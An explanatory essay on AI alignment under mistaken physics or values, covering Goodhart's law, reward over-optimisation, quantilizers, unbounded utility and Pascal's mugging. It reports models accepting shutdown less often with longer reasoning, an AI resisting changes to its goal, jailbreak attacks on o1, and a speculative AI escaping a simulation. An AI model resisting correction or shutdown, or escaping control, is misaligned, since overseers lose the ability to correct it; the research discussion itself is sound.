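Yudkowsky still thinks physical barriers can be useful, such as a metal cage around the computer that blocks radio signals. In his view, designers should first try to build an AI that wouldn't misuse any power it gained. They should then assume they have failed, and add barriers that would hold an AI whose abilities are realistic and limited by the known laws of physics. An assumption about physics is acceptable in this second line of defense because a mistake there leads to disaster only if the first has also failed.

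There may be too many assumptions to remove, and some may be too well hidden, which is the reply gjm imagined Armstrong making in 2013. The test reveals a dependence only if somebody thinks to ask about it. Even a repair that seems to remove a dependence can keep it in another form, as Elithrion's proposal to fix the measuring program in Armstrong's design did.

As a more modest fallback, Arbital says that if an AI would fail catastrophically because its designers were wrong about the laws of physics, they should at least mark that assumption prominently. Computer scientists did something similar with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of results depended on it, but papers usually stated it as a condition, so researchers knew which results to check when it was refuted. Brunner and colleagues then showed that an older, weaker hypothesis, which still seems plausible, can support the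 usual kind of argument.

Cryptographers also prepare replacements before they need them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* notes that NIST chose a backup for its main new encryption standard in 2025. CIRG recommends combining methods that depend on different mathematical problems. An attacker then has to solve both problems to read a message. AI designers could likewise combine several safeguards, provided that no single discovery would defeat them all.

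People need time to act even if they have a list of assumptions and a backup. Past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security. An AI might be the first to learn that one of its designers' assumptions was false, and it could act on this before anyone looked at the list. The AI would therefore need to know which assumptions its designers were relying on, and to stop and tell them when it found one was false.

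## Does more computation make nearly right values go wrong?

Even if every assumption behind a design holds, the AI's goal may be only nearly right. More computation lets an AI examine more options before choosing, including strange ones that a weaker AI would never have found. The AI's values wouldn't change, but the option it rates highest might be one people would hate.

Researchers usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a mild form, regressional Goodhart, in which a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, but should still do better than by picking at random. In extremal Goodhart, a strong search reaches cases outside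 the range where the correlation held. A coach who could pick the tallest man on record would get Robert Wadlow, who was 272 centimeters tall and needed leg braces to walk.

### Normal errors and heavy tails

Suppose an AI gives each option a score equal to its true value plus an error, then picks the option with the highest score. The values and errors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

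With 1,000 options, the highest score averages about 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to the scores, so the true value of the top-scoring option averages half of that, about 2.3. With a million options, the highest score averages about 6.88 and the true value about 3.4. Adding options therefore widens the gap between score and true value, but it also raises the true value of the option picked.

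This remains true even if the scores are mostly error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors, which is that the real share of a high score is

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the real share is only a tenth. The pick's expected true value still rises, from about 1.0 with 1,000 options to 1.5 with a million.

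The result is very different if large errors are more common. In a normal distribution, an error of 6 is more than a million times rarer than an error of 3. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it might be only about eight times rarer. The last column of this table uses such a distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) for the errors but keeps the same true values.

| Number of options | Expected true value of the pick, normal error | Expected true value of the pick, heavy-tailed error |
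|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.035 |

Among a million options, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically around 100, and no option's true value is close to that large. The AI therefore more or less picks the option with the largest error, whose true value is about average. An AI choosing among only ten options would do better.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They considered the expected true value of options that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, this expected value returns to the average for all options if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. It grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that if the error follows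 a power law with a heavier tail than the true value's, higher scores among the top options tend to mean lower true value.

Whether a stronger search would lead an AI with roughly human values to disaster depends less on the usual size of the errors in its values than on how large those errors are for strange outcomes and how many such outcomes the AI can reach.

A light tail is not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the AI scores very good and very bad options perfectly but makes normal errors, with a standard deviation of 2, about options whose true value is between −1 and 1. An option can score 10 by really being worth 10, which has a probability of about 10^−23. Or it can be worth at most 1 and have an error of at least 9, which is vastly more likely. However hard the AI searches, its pick is therefore never likely to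 be worth more than 1. (The paper says that the expected value goes to 0 in the limit, but by its own definitions it should go to 1.)

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores of two real reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. But the researchers think the errors probably aren't independent of the true value, and they couldn't search every possible text for extreme scores.

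### Goals that leave something out

An AI's goal can also be wrong because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

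Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. As it shifts resources towards its goal, the total rises at first, and can reach 20 when all four amounts are 5. But nothing in its goal makes it stop there, and it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two, a total of about 14.1. A weak optimiser that ran out of time halfway would have left the total higher than it was at the start.

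The loss stops there because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers worlds in which an AI can always get a little more of what its goal mentions by giving up more of something else. It has two conditions:

- If the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one of the things the goal omits can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

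Under these conditions, an AI that fully optimises its goal will push the world below any given level of value, if the omitted thing can fall far enough. In the proof, the first condition guarantees that, among the possible worlds people would rate at or above that level, one scores highest by the AI's goal. But the AI can score higher still by taking a little more from the omitted thing and adding to something its goal includes, so the world it chooses must be below that level.

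A discovery could make the second condition true. If present technology limits how much an AI can harm something its goal ignores, new physics or better planning might remove that limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. One is to make the AI keep everything its goal omits at its present level, but this requires measuring the AI's impact, which is difficult. The other is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the things that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the example, people would ask for revenue and engagement at first and stop the system when all four amounts were equal. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people can intervene. A large increase in computation could make the system change the world too quickly. The system must also let people change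 its goal, which an AI that protects its goal would resist.

A reward function can include everything its designers value and still slightly reward the wrong thing. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach its goal through a useful intermediate state. Reaching the goal earns M points, but the agent then needs a very long time to get back. The designers' proxy differs from the true reward only in that it adds M/20 points for each step spent in the intermediate state. If M is 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there and never reach the goal.

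An AI that learned its values from people could easily make this mistake, just as it might take "keep to the right" for a terminal value. A weak planner might pursue the real goal out of habit, but a strong one would notice that it could earn more by staying where it was.

### Over-optimisation in trained models

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models in 2022. They needed the true value of a very large number of answers, so instead of asking people, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

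They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces answers with higher proxy scores. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the old one. For best-of-n sampling,

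K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of K, the gold scores followed these curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues estimated from the results. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, best-of-n sampling would work best with about 1,400 answers. With 200 billion, the chosen answer would be no better than the model's first.

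Gao and colleagues found the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation did less harm. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The researchers attributed β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They also warned that the curves might not hold for an AI that could deliberately manipulate its proxy.

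Later work mostly supports the general picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled an important gap in the 2022 results by working out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

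√min(ln M, K)

When K is larger than ln M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. The proof applies to any method of using the comparisons, because an AI can't select for preferences it has no information about.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At each size they recorded the best gold score the proxy could achieve with up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, though, a curve in ln M without the square root fitted almost as well.

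More data therefore helps very slowly. By the formula alone, doubling the improvement available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. An AI that gains much more computation but learns nothing more about what people want would soon reach the limit of what it could safely do with the extra computation. The proof assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, so it may not apply to decisions in which a few options are far better or worse than the rest.

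### Longer reasoning in current models

Language models can also use extra computation to reason for longer before they answer. This differs from searching harder for a high score because the model may use the time to notice a mistake or reconsider what the user wants. Longer reasoning has improved models' behavior in some tests and worsened it in others.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which nine models did worse when they reasoned for longer. One set of questions asked whether the model accepted being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71 or 72 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

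A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do. Claude Sonnet 4's answers often expressed doubt about whether its preference was real or simulated, and nobody tested whether it would resist being switched off. All of these models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for designers to test a model at every length of reasoning it will use.

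On ordinary tasks, longer reasoning sometimes led models away from a good first answer. Gema and colleagues asked how many pieces of fruit someone had and added irrelevant mathematics to the question. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave them less weight and gave more to sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

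Reasoning can also help a model follow its safety rules. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked the company's o1 models with prompts designed to make them misbehave. Many attacks worked less often when the models had more time to reason, and some almost stopped working. The main exceptions included requests where the rules were ambiguous. This fits the idea that computation helps a model apply a rule but can't supply what the rule leaves out.

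Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models the same questions many times, covering science, programming and safety. They then divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that the model repeats every time, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

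By contrast, deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of variance in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced variance much more, as expected from statistics.

These results are some evidence against the picture of an AI that steadily pursues a slightly wrong goal, since current models tend to fail in less organised ways. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, and they expect that bias from a badly specified goal could come to dominate as models improve. If a model's total error is 100, with 80 from variance and 20 from bias, averaging 16 independent attempts cuts the variance to 5 and leaves the bias at 20. The extra computation removes three-quarters of the error, and most of what remains comes from the model's wrong goal.

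### Is human value fragile?

How much a small error matters also depends on what human values are like. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it came in detail from human values. He imagined that a mind with nearly all human values except boredom might find the best experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or being in love without caring whether it had discovered anything or had anyone to love.

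Whether Yudkowsky is right depends partly on how the things we value combine. An AI might maximise nine of ten valued things, each measured from 0 to 1, and reduce the tenth to 0. The future would then be worth 9 out of 10 if its value is the sum of the ten, but 0 if it is their product. His most convincing examples are things such as consciousness, without which the others might have no value. It is less clear that losing humor or music would make everything else worthless.

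Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, suggested in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) that AI systems might learn human values as well as image generators learn human faces. Faces are complicated too, and a face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators learn to draw convincing faces without anybody specifying what a nose is.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would miss something as important as boredom. But an image generator produces typical faces. When researchers instead search for the image a recognition system rates highest, they often get a pattern no person would recognise. An AI could likewise understand ordinary human life very well and still be wrong about the outcome it rates highest.

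The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith pointed out in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that the argument from fragility applies to human values too. No two people want exactly the same things. If any small difference is disastrous under extreme optimisation, a future optimised for one person might be nearly worthless to another. People who fear an AI with slightly wrong values would then have to explain why they would trust a human with the same power.

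One possible answer is that people would agree if they knew more and thought for long enough. Carlsmith had already questioned this kind of answer in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). A person could reflect in many ways, perhaps reaching different conclusions, and there may be no fact about which of the resulting idealised selves has the right to decide. An AI with more computation could follow each path of reflection further, but it still wouldn't know which path to take.

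Another answer is that most people don't want a universe devoted to a single thing. If two people each value a resource in proportion to the amount they get, an equal split gives each of them half the value of having it all. If they value it in proportion to the square root of the amount, an equal split gives each of them about 71 per cent. In the second case, differences between people's values, or between theirs and an AI's, would be much less dangerous as long as neither side took everything, but an AI that maximised one slightly wrong set of values would have no reason to share.

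### Limiting the search

If extreme optimisation is the problem, designers could limit how hard the AI optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by its own utility function, then chooses at random from the top fraction q, weighted by those probabilities. With q at 0.01, it chooses from the best 1 per cent.

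No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If a person in the same job would have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one in ten thousand chance. This holds even if the designers can't describe the catastrophe and however badly the utility function misjudges it.

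Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since a particular kind of bad answer is at most n times as likely to appear among n attempts as in one. A limit on K gives a weaker guarantee because K is an average. Suppose a model used to give a certain answer once in a million times and now gives it once in a thousand. The answer is a thousand times as common, but the change adds less than 0.01 to K. Kwa and colleagues showed that if errors are heavy-tailed, such rare answers can raise a model's expected reward without limit while K stays close to zero.

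A quantilizer may be safe without being very useful. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer that chose from the top 0.1 per cent of options would get an expected true value of only about 0.29. As q became smaller, the expected true value would fall towards the average for the base distribution.

The guarantee also weakens when the AI makes many decisions. If it chooses from the top tenth of actions six times, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as it would be if people were choosing. A catastrophe that requires several unusual steps could then be much more likely than the bound for a single decision. Designers could apply the limit to whole plans instead, but they would then need to know how likely people were to carry out each plan.

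The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm doesn't assume any particular laws of physics, so it still holds after a discovery. But the expected harm of the base distribution may rise, because actions that used to be harmless might become dangerous once someone has built machines that use the new physics. A quantilizer that imitated people from before the discovery would also make little use of what it had learned about the new physics, because those people would hardly ever take an action that depended on it.

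## What if physics allows unlimited resources?

Suppose designers give an AI the goal of creating as many worthwhile lives as it can, with no upper limit. They may think a limit is unnecessary because there is only so much matter to make people from and so much energy to keep them alive. In the 2013 thread, Shmi feared that a goal might become unbounded at one end. This could happen if a discovery removed the physical limit, and the AI might then sacrifice everything else to pursue one enormous possibility.

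### How much could a computer do?

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that an operation that loses one bit of information must release at least k_B × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a computer that uses one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second. But Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle work without them.

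Lloyd's own limit is that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A quantum system with that much energy can't change from one distinguishable state to another any faster. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counted as energy, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, roughly 10^32 times as many as today's fastest supercomputers. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever get close to this limit.

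The accelerating expansion of the universe limits total computation, because anything beyond a certain distance, the cosmic horizon, is moving away too fast for us to reach. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated that a civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The horizon also gives off faint radiation, which sets a minimum temperature and so a minimum energy for processing each bit. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives a limit of about 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the entire future.

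These limits aren't equally secure. Landauer's limit depends on the principle that physical processes move information but never destroy it, which physicists would be very reluctant to give up. Lloyd's bound could hold and still lose its practical importance, because a new source of energy would allow more operations without breaking it. Krauss and Starkman assume that the energy driving the universe's expansion has a constant density. If that energy faded, the horizon might disappear, which would bring far more matter within reach.

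Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value we can create is finite unless our understanding of physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. In one estimate, they calculate that the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings, 3 × 10^42 kilograms, could make about 4 × 10^40 people weighing 70 kilograms each, ignoring the need for food and air. But they don't claim that the probability of infinite value is zero. An AI that maximises expected value may give more weight to the small chance that current physics is wrong than to everything it could achieve if current physics is right.

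### A machine that almost certainly won't work

Manfred, another commenter in the 2013 thread, described an AI that builds an infinite-power machine even though it is almost sure the machine can't work. Suppose an AI can either create 4 × 10^40 people for certain or spend the same resources on a machine that has one chance in 10^50 of working and would support 10^100 people if it did. The expected number of people is 4 × 10^40 for the safe plan and 10^50 for the machine, so the AI builds the machine, which almost certainly fails and leaves it with no people at all.

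This AI wants exactly what it wanted before. It has given new physics a probability above zero, as any reasonable scientist would, but has not discovered any. It resembles the AI that based its actions on improbable hidden souls, except that here the improbable worlds determine what the AI does because so much is at stake in them.

Such possibilities cancel out only if the machine is almost exactly as likely to destroy 10^100 people somewhere as to create that many. If the good outcome is even one part in a million more likely than the bad one, the machine still has an expected net gain of about 10^44 people, 2,500 times as many as the safe plan would create.

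Yudkowsky described the same problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However implausible the threat is, he can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

If there is no largest payoff, the expected value may not exist. For example, hypothesis k in a numbered list might have a probability of 2^−k and a payoff of 3^k points. The probabilities add up to 1, but hypothesis k contributes 2^−k × 3^k, or 1.5^k, to the expected value. The first ten hypotheses contribute a total of 170 points and the first twenty about 9,970, and the total grows without limit. If every second payoff is negative, the running total swings between positive and negative by larger and larger amounts and never approaches a fixed value.

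### De Blanc's theorems

That list was made up, and a sensible AI might give vast payoffs much smaller probabilities. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that this can't work for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability above zero. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities are all well defined only if the function is bounded, meaning that it stays between some lowest and highest value.

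De Blanc's agent sends the world a number and gets a number back. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that fits what it has seen. It assigns each a probability of at least some positive amount that a computer could calculate, as the universal prior does. The proof compares how fast probabilities can fall with how fast payoffs can rise.

- Take an input the agent hasn't tried, and let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for it.
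- B grows so erratically fast that no computable function stays ahead of it. Whatever function we choose, B exceeds it infinitely often.
- For each B(j), there is a hypothesis that fits all the evidence and under which the agent's utility is at least B(j) in size.
- The probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than some computable rate. B therefore overtakes them infinitely often, and each time the product of probability and utility is at least 1 in size.

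A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing, as AIXI does. If the agent's utility has no upper limit given what it has observed, and a computer can find outcomes above any given level, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent can't fix this by collecting evidence, because infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause the problem fit any finite set of observations.

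De Blanc suggested several ways to avoid the problem. Designers could exclude some computable worlds from those the agent considers, or use a utility function that no computer can calculate. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc compared to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Goals about the outside world might avoid the problem, although de Blanc thought the argument might also cover some of them. The simplest solution was a bounded utility function. The self-modifying agents that Everitt and colleagues studied already have one.

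A real AI can't add up infinitely many hypotheses, so it would have to stop somewhere, and its choice could depend on where it stopped. In the list above, suppose plan A pays off under the first ten hypotheses and plan B only under the thirteenth. An AI that considers twelve hypotheses gives plan A 170 points and plan B nothing. With a little more computation, it considers the thirteenth, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192 and a payoff of about 1.6 million. Plan B is now worth about 195 points, so the AI switches to it, and it might switch again with more computation.

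### If the universe is already infinite

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* examines what follows if the universe already contains infinite value. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that space is infinite, with much the same mixture of matter everywhere. If so, there would be infinitely many people, some happy and others miserable.

An AI that values the sum of all lives can ignore people it can't affect only if their number is finite. If the total is already infinite, saving a billion people leaves it infinite. If there is infinite good and infinite bad, the total is undefined. A total-maximising AI might therefore find that all its acts are equally good, which Bostrom called infinitarian paralysis.

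Being unsure whether the universe is infinite doesn't help the AI much. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of infinite positive value whatever it does, every act has an infinite expected value. Expected value then can't distinguish an act that saves a city in the other 99 per cent of cases from one that destroys it.

Designers could tell the AI to compare only what each act changes. Under known physics, those changes are finite because the cosmological horizon limits how far an act's effects can reach. If a discovery removed that limit, an act might have infinitely many good and bad effects. Designers could instead have the AI give people less weight the further away they are. This keeps the total finite, but it makes a person's importance depend on where they live.

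### Universes with more room

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Wei Dai (2014) considered how the amount of available computation affects what we should do, given human values. Dai used a model of moral uncertainty that Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed, in which each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament. The delegates can trade votes, including votes about what to do in different possible universes.

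Suppose the parliament thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the universe can support 10^50 lives and a 1 per cent chance that it can support 10^100. Delegates who want as many good lives as possible will care almost entirely about the larger universe, because it contributes 10^98 lives to the expected total. They would trade their votes in the smaller universe for a little more influence in the larger one. Delegates who care mainly about something like keeping promises have no reason to prefer the larger universe, so they would accept the trade. The same mixture of values should therefore lead the AI to put very little effort into increasing the number of lives if the universe turns out to be small, and a great deal if it turns out to be large.

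An AI that had spent years protecting people's promises and traditions might learn that physics allows much more computation and start converting everything into new lives. It would be keeping to a bargain that no actual person had made, and to people who rejected the parliament model, its values would simply seem to have changed.

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) suggests that if other universes contain much more computing power than ours, some of them may be running simulations of us. Our descendants' AI could spend part of its resources looking for ways to affect those universes, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the computer running the simulation or by persuading the simulators to let it out. It might also influence universes that contain halting oracles, devices that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. If someone there asked a question whose answer depended on what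 we decide, our decision would affect what they do.

Dai was not recommending that anyone try this now. He thought it would be very easy to make a philosophical mistake, such as misjudging how to value the unfamiliar beings in another universe, and no experiment could reveal it. He therefore wanted AIs whose philosophical ability grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' errors instead of just deferring to them. When he asked himself whether his proposal was a form of Pascal's mugging, he answered, "I'm not sure," but pointed out that he was asking people to get into a position where they could work out the answer, which isn't the same as paying the mugger. That distinction seems fair for people, who can think about a problem and leave it for later, but an AI that maximises expected value would presumably act on its current estimate.

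### What would it cost to ignore tiny chances?

Designers who want to prevent this behavior can give the AI a bounded utility function or have it ignore very small probabilities.

The economist Robin Hanson made another proposal in response to Pascal's mugging. If a vast number of people exist, only a few of them can decide what happens to all the rest, so the more people there are, the lower your chance of being one of those few should be. Hanson's argument applies to people and wouldn't protect an AI that cares about paperclips. Yudkowsky later generalised it into a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any hypothesis in proportion to how much influence it would give the agent.

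All three remedies give the list of hypotheses with payoffs of 3^k a finite expected value.

| Remedy | What changes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Infinite |
| Bounded utility | No payoff counts as more than 1,000 points | About 47 |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Any hypothesis with a probability below one in a million counts for nothing | About 6,650 |
| Leverage penalty | The AI divides each probability by the payoff and gives the remainder to worlds with no payoff | 1 |

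Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous values has a serious drawback. They imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the probability that it works is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

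Every trade seems to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems worse than the first. There are only three ways to resolve this conflict. A "timid" theory rejects one of the trades, however much the devil adds to the prize. A "reckless" theory accepts that the last ticket is the best. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas leave this option mostly to others and work out the consequences of the first two.

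Bounded utility is timid. Suppose an AI gives a world with n good lives a value of

n / (n + 10 billion)

so that no world can be worth more than 1. A trillion lives are worth about 0.99, and the AI won't risk them for the infinite-power machine unless it is at least 99 per cent sure that the machine will work. But if the AI learns that a trillion people are already living well in distant galaxies, creating a billion good lives on Earth becomes over 9,000 times less valuable to it than it would be in an empty universe. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of dependence implausible. We wouldn't say that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty had become trivial because things went well long ago in another galaxy.

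A bounded AI can also focus on improbable possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world's value is already close to the maximum, so benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the theory is true, helping even a few people adds much more. By a bounded standard, the citizens might therefore do best to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the theory is true. An AI that had succeeded at nearly everything might likewise act mainly on the remote chance that its records were false.

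The lower bound may be even harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas point out that extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. An AI with a lower bound on its utility function would treat further suffering as almost unimportant once there was enough of it.

Ignoring small probabilities creates its own problem, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Ten years of happy life might have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go is extremely improbable. More computation or new physics could easily give an AI a more detailed model of the world, and if the AI ignored every outcome below a probability threshold, it might then start to ignore ordinary good outcomes.

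Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and using the extremes at either end only to break ties. The repaired rule doesn't depend on how finely anyone describes the outcomes, but it still needs a probability threshold. An AI with a threshold of 0.00001 would refuse every gamble whose chance of a prize was just below that. It could still give up any certain benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one, which hardly seems more sensible.

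The leverage penalty doesn't resolve the devil's paradox, because it affects only what an AI believes. An AI that believes the devil's odds and has an unbounded goal will still make all 50,000 trades. The penalty may also prevent an AI from believing the truth, as Yudkowsky recognized. Suppose a new theory implies that anyone who builds a certain machine can support 10^500 lives. The penalty divides the probability that the AI is in that position by 10^500. If each experiment made the theory 3.5 million times more likely relative to its rivals, the AI would need about 77 independent experiments to cancel the penalty. Human physicists would have been convinced long before then, and might already be using the machine.

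Designers could accept recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under very weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any finite payoff it could have for certain. Such an agent could not resist Manfred's machine. It would also prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results. After playing one, it would want to trade its winnings for another try, however much it had won.

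A bounded utility function looks like the safest of these remedies for an AI, since it at least guarantees that expected utilities exist. But it protects people only if the designers choose the bound well, and nobody knows what bound would match human values, or whether human values are bounded at all.

### Could an AI ever believe in a halting oracle?

An AI that gives some possibilities zero probability has the opposite problem. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes the main guarantee behind the universal prior: its predictions quickly approach the correct ones if the process that produces the observations is computable. A world with hypercomputation doesn't meet this condition and starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

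Suppose explorers find a box that seems to be a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this. If the box passed a million tests, people might suspect that it did something no ordinary computer could. An AI whose prior contained only computable worlds would never suspect this. It would conclude that some enormous ordinary computation was producing the answers, just as AIXI-atomic explained quantum physics by a gigantic classical computer.

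This could matter a lot if the box were genuine. The AI would give no weight to any plan that depended on the box being right about infinitely many programs, even if its designers would have thought it worth trying. It would also ignore the universes with halting oracles that Dai mentions, whatever value they might contain.

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that no finite amount of evidence distinguishes an oracle from an ordinary computer. To answer correctly about the first million programs, a computer needs only the number of them that ever stop, which fits in 20 bits. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest must then run forever. This might take longer than the age of our universe, but the universal prior doesn't penalise slow programs. The AI could therefore predict the box's answers quite well without believing in oracles. People can't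 confirm their suspicion that the box is an oracle either, because they can't check by waiting that a program runs forever.

The reply is right about the evidence, but two AIs that expect the same observations can still make different choices. If one gives hypercomputation a probability of one in 10^50 and the other gives it zero, they may predict the same result for every test of the box. But the first might use all its resources to pursue the chance that an oracle would let it create unlimited value, while the second would ignore that possibility. Designers could add worlds with halting oracles to the AI's list, but the list would always leave out a more powerful kind of oracle, such as one that can tell whether programs that consult the first oracle will halt. The longer list would still include all the computable worlds, so de Blanc's theorems would still apply.

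## Do current AI systems act differently when they believe the world is different?

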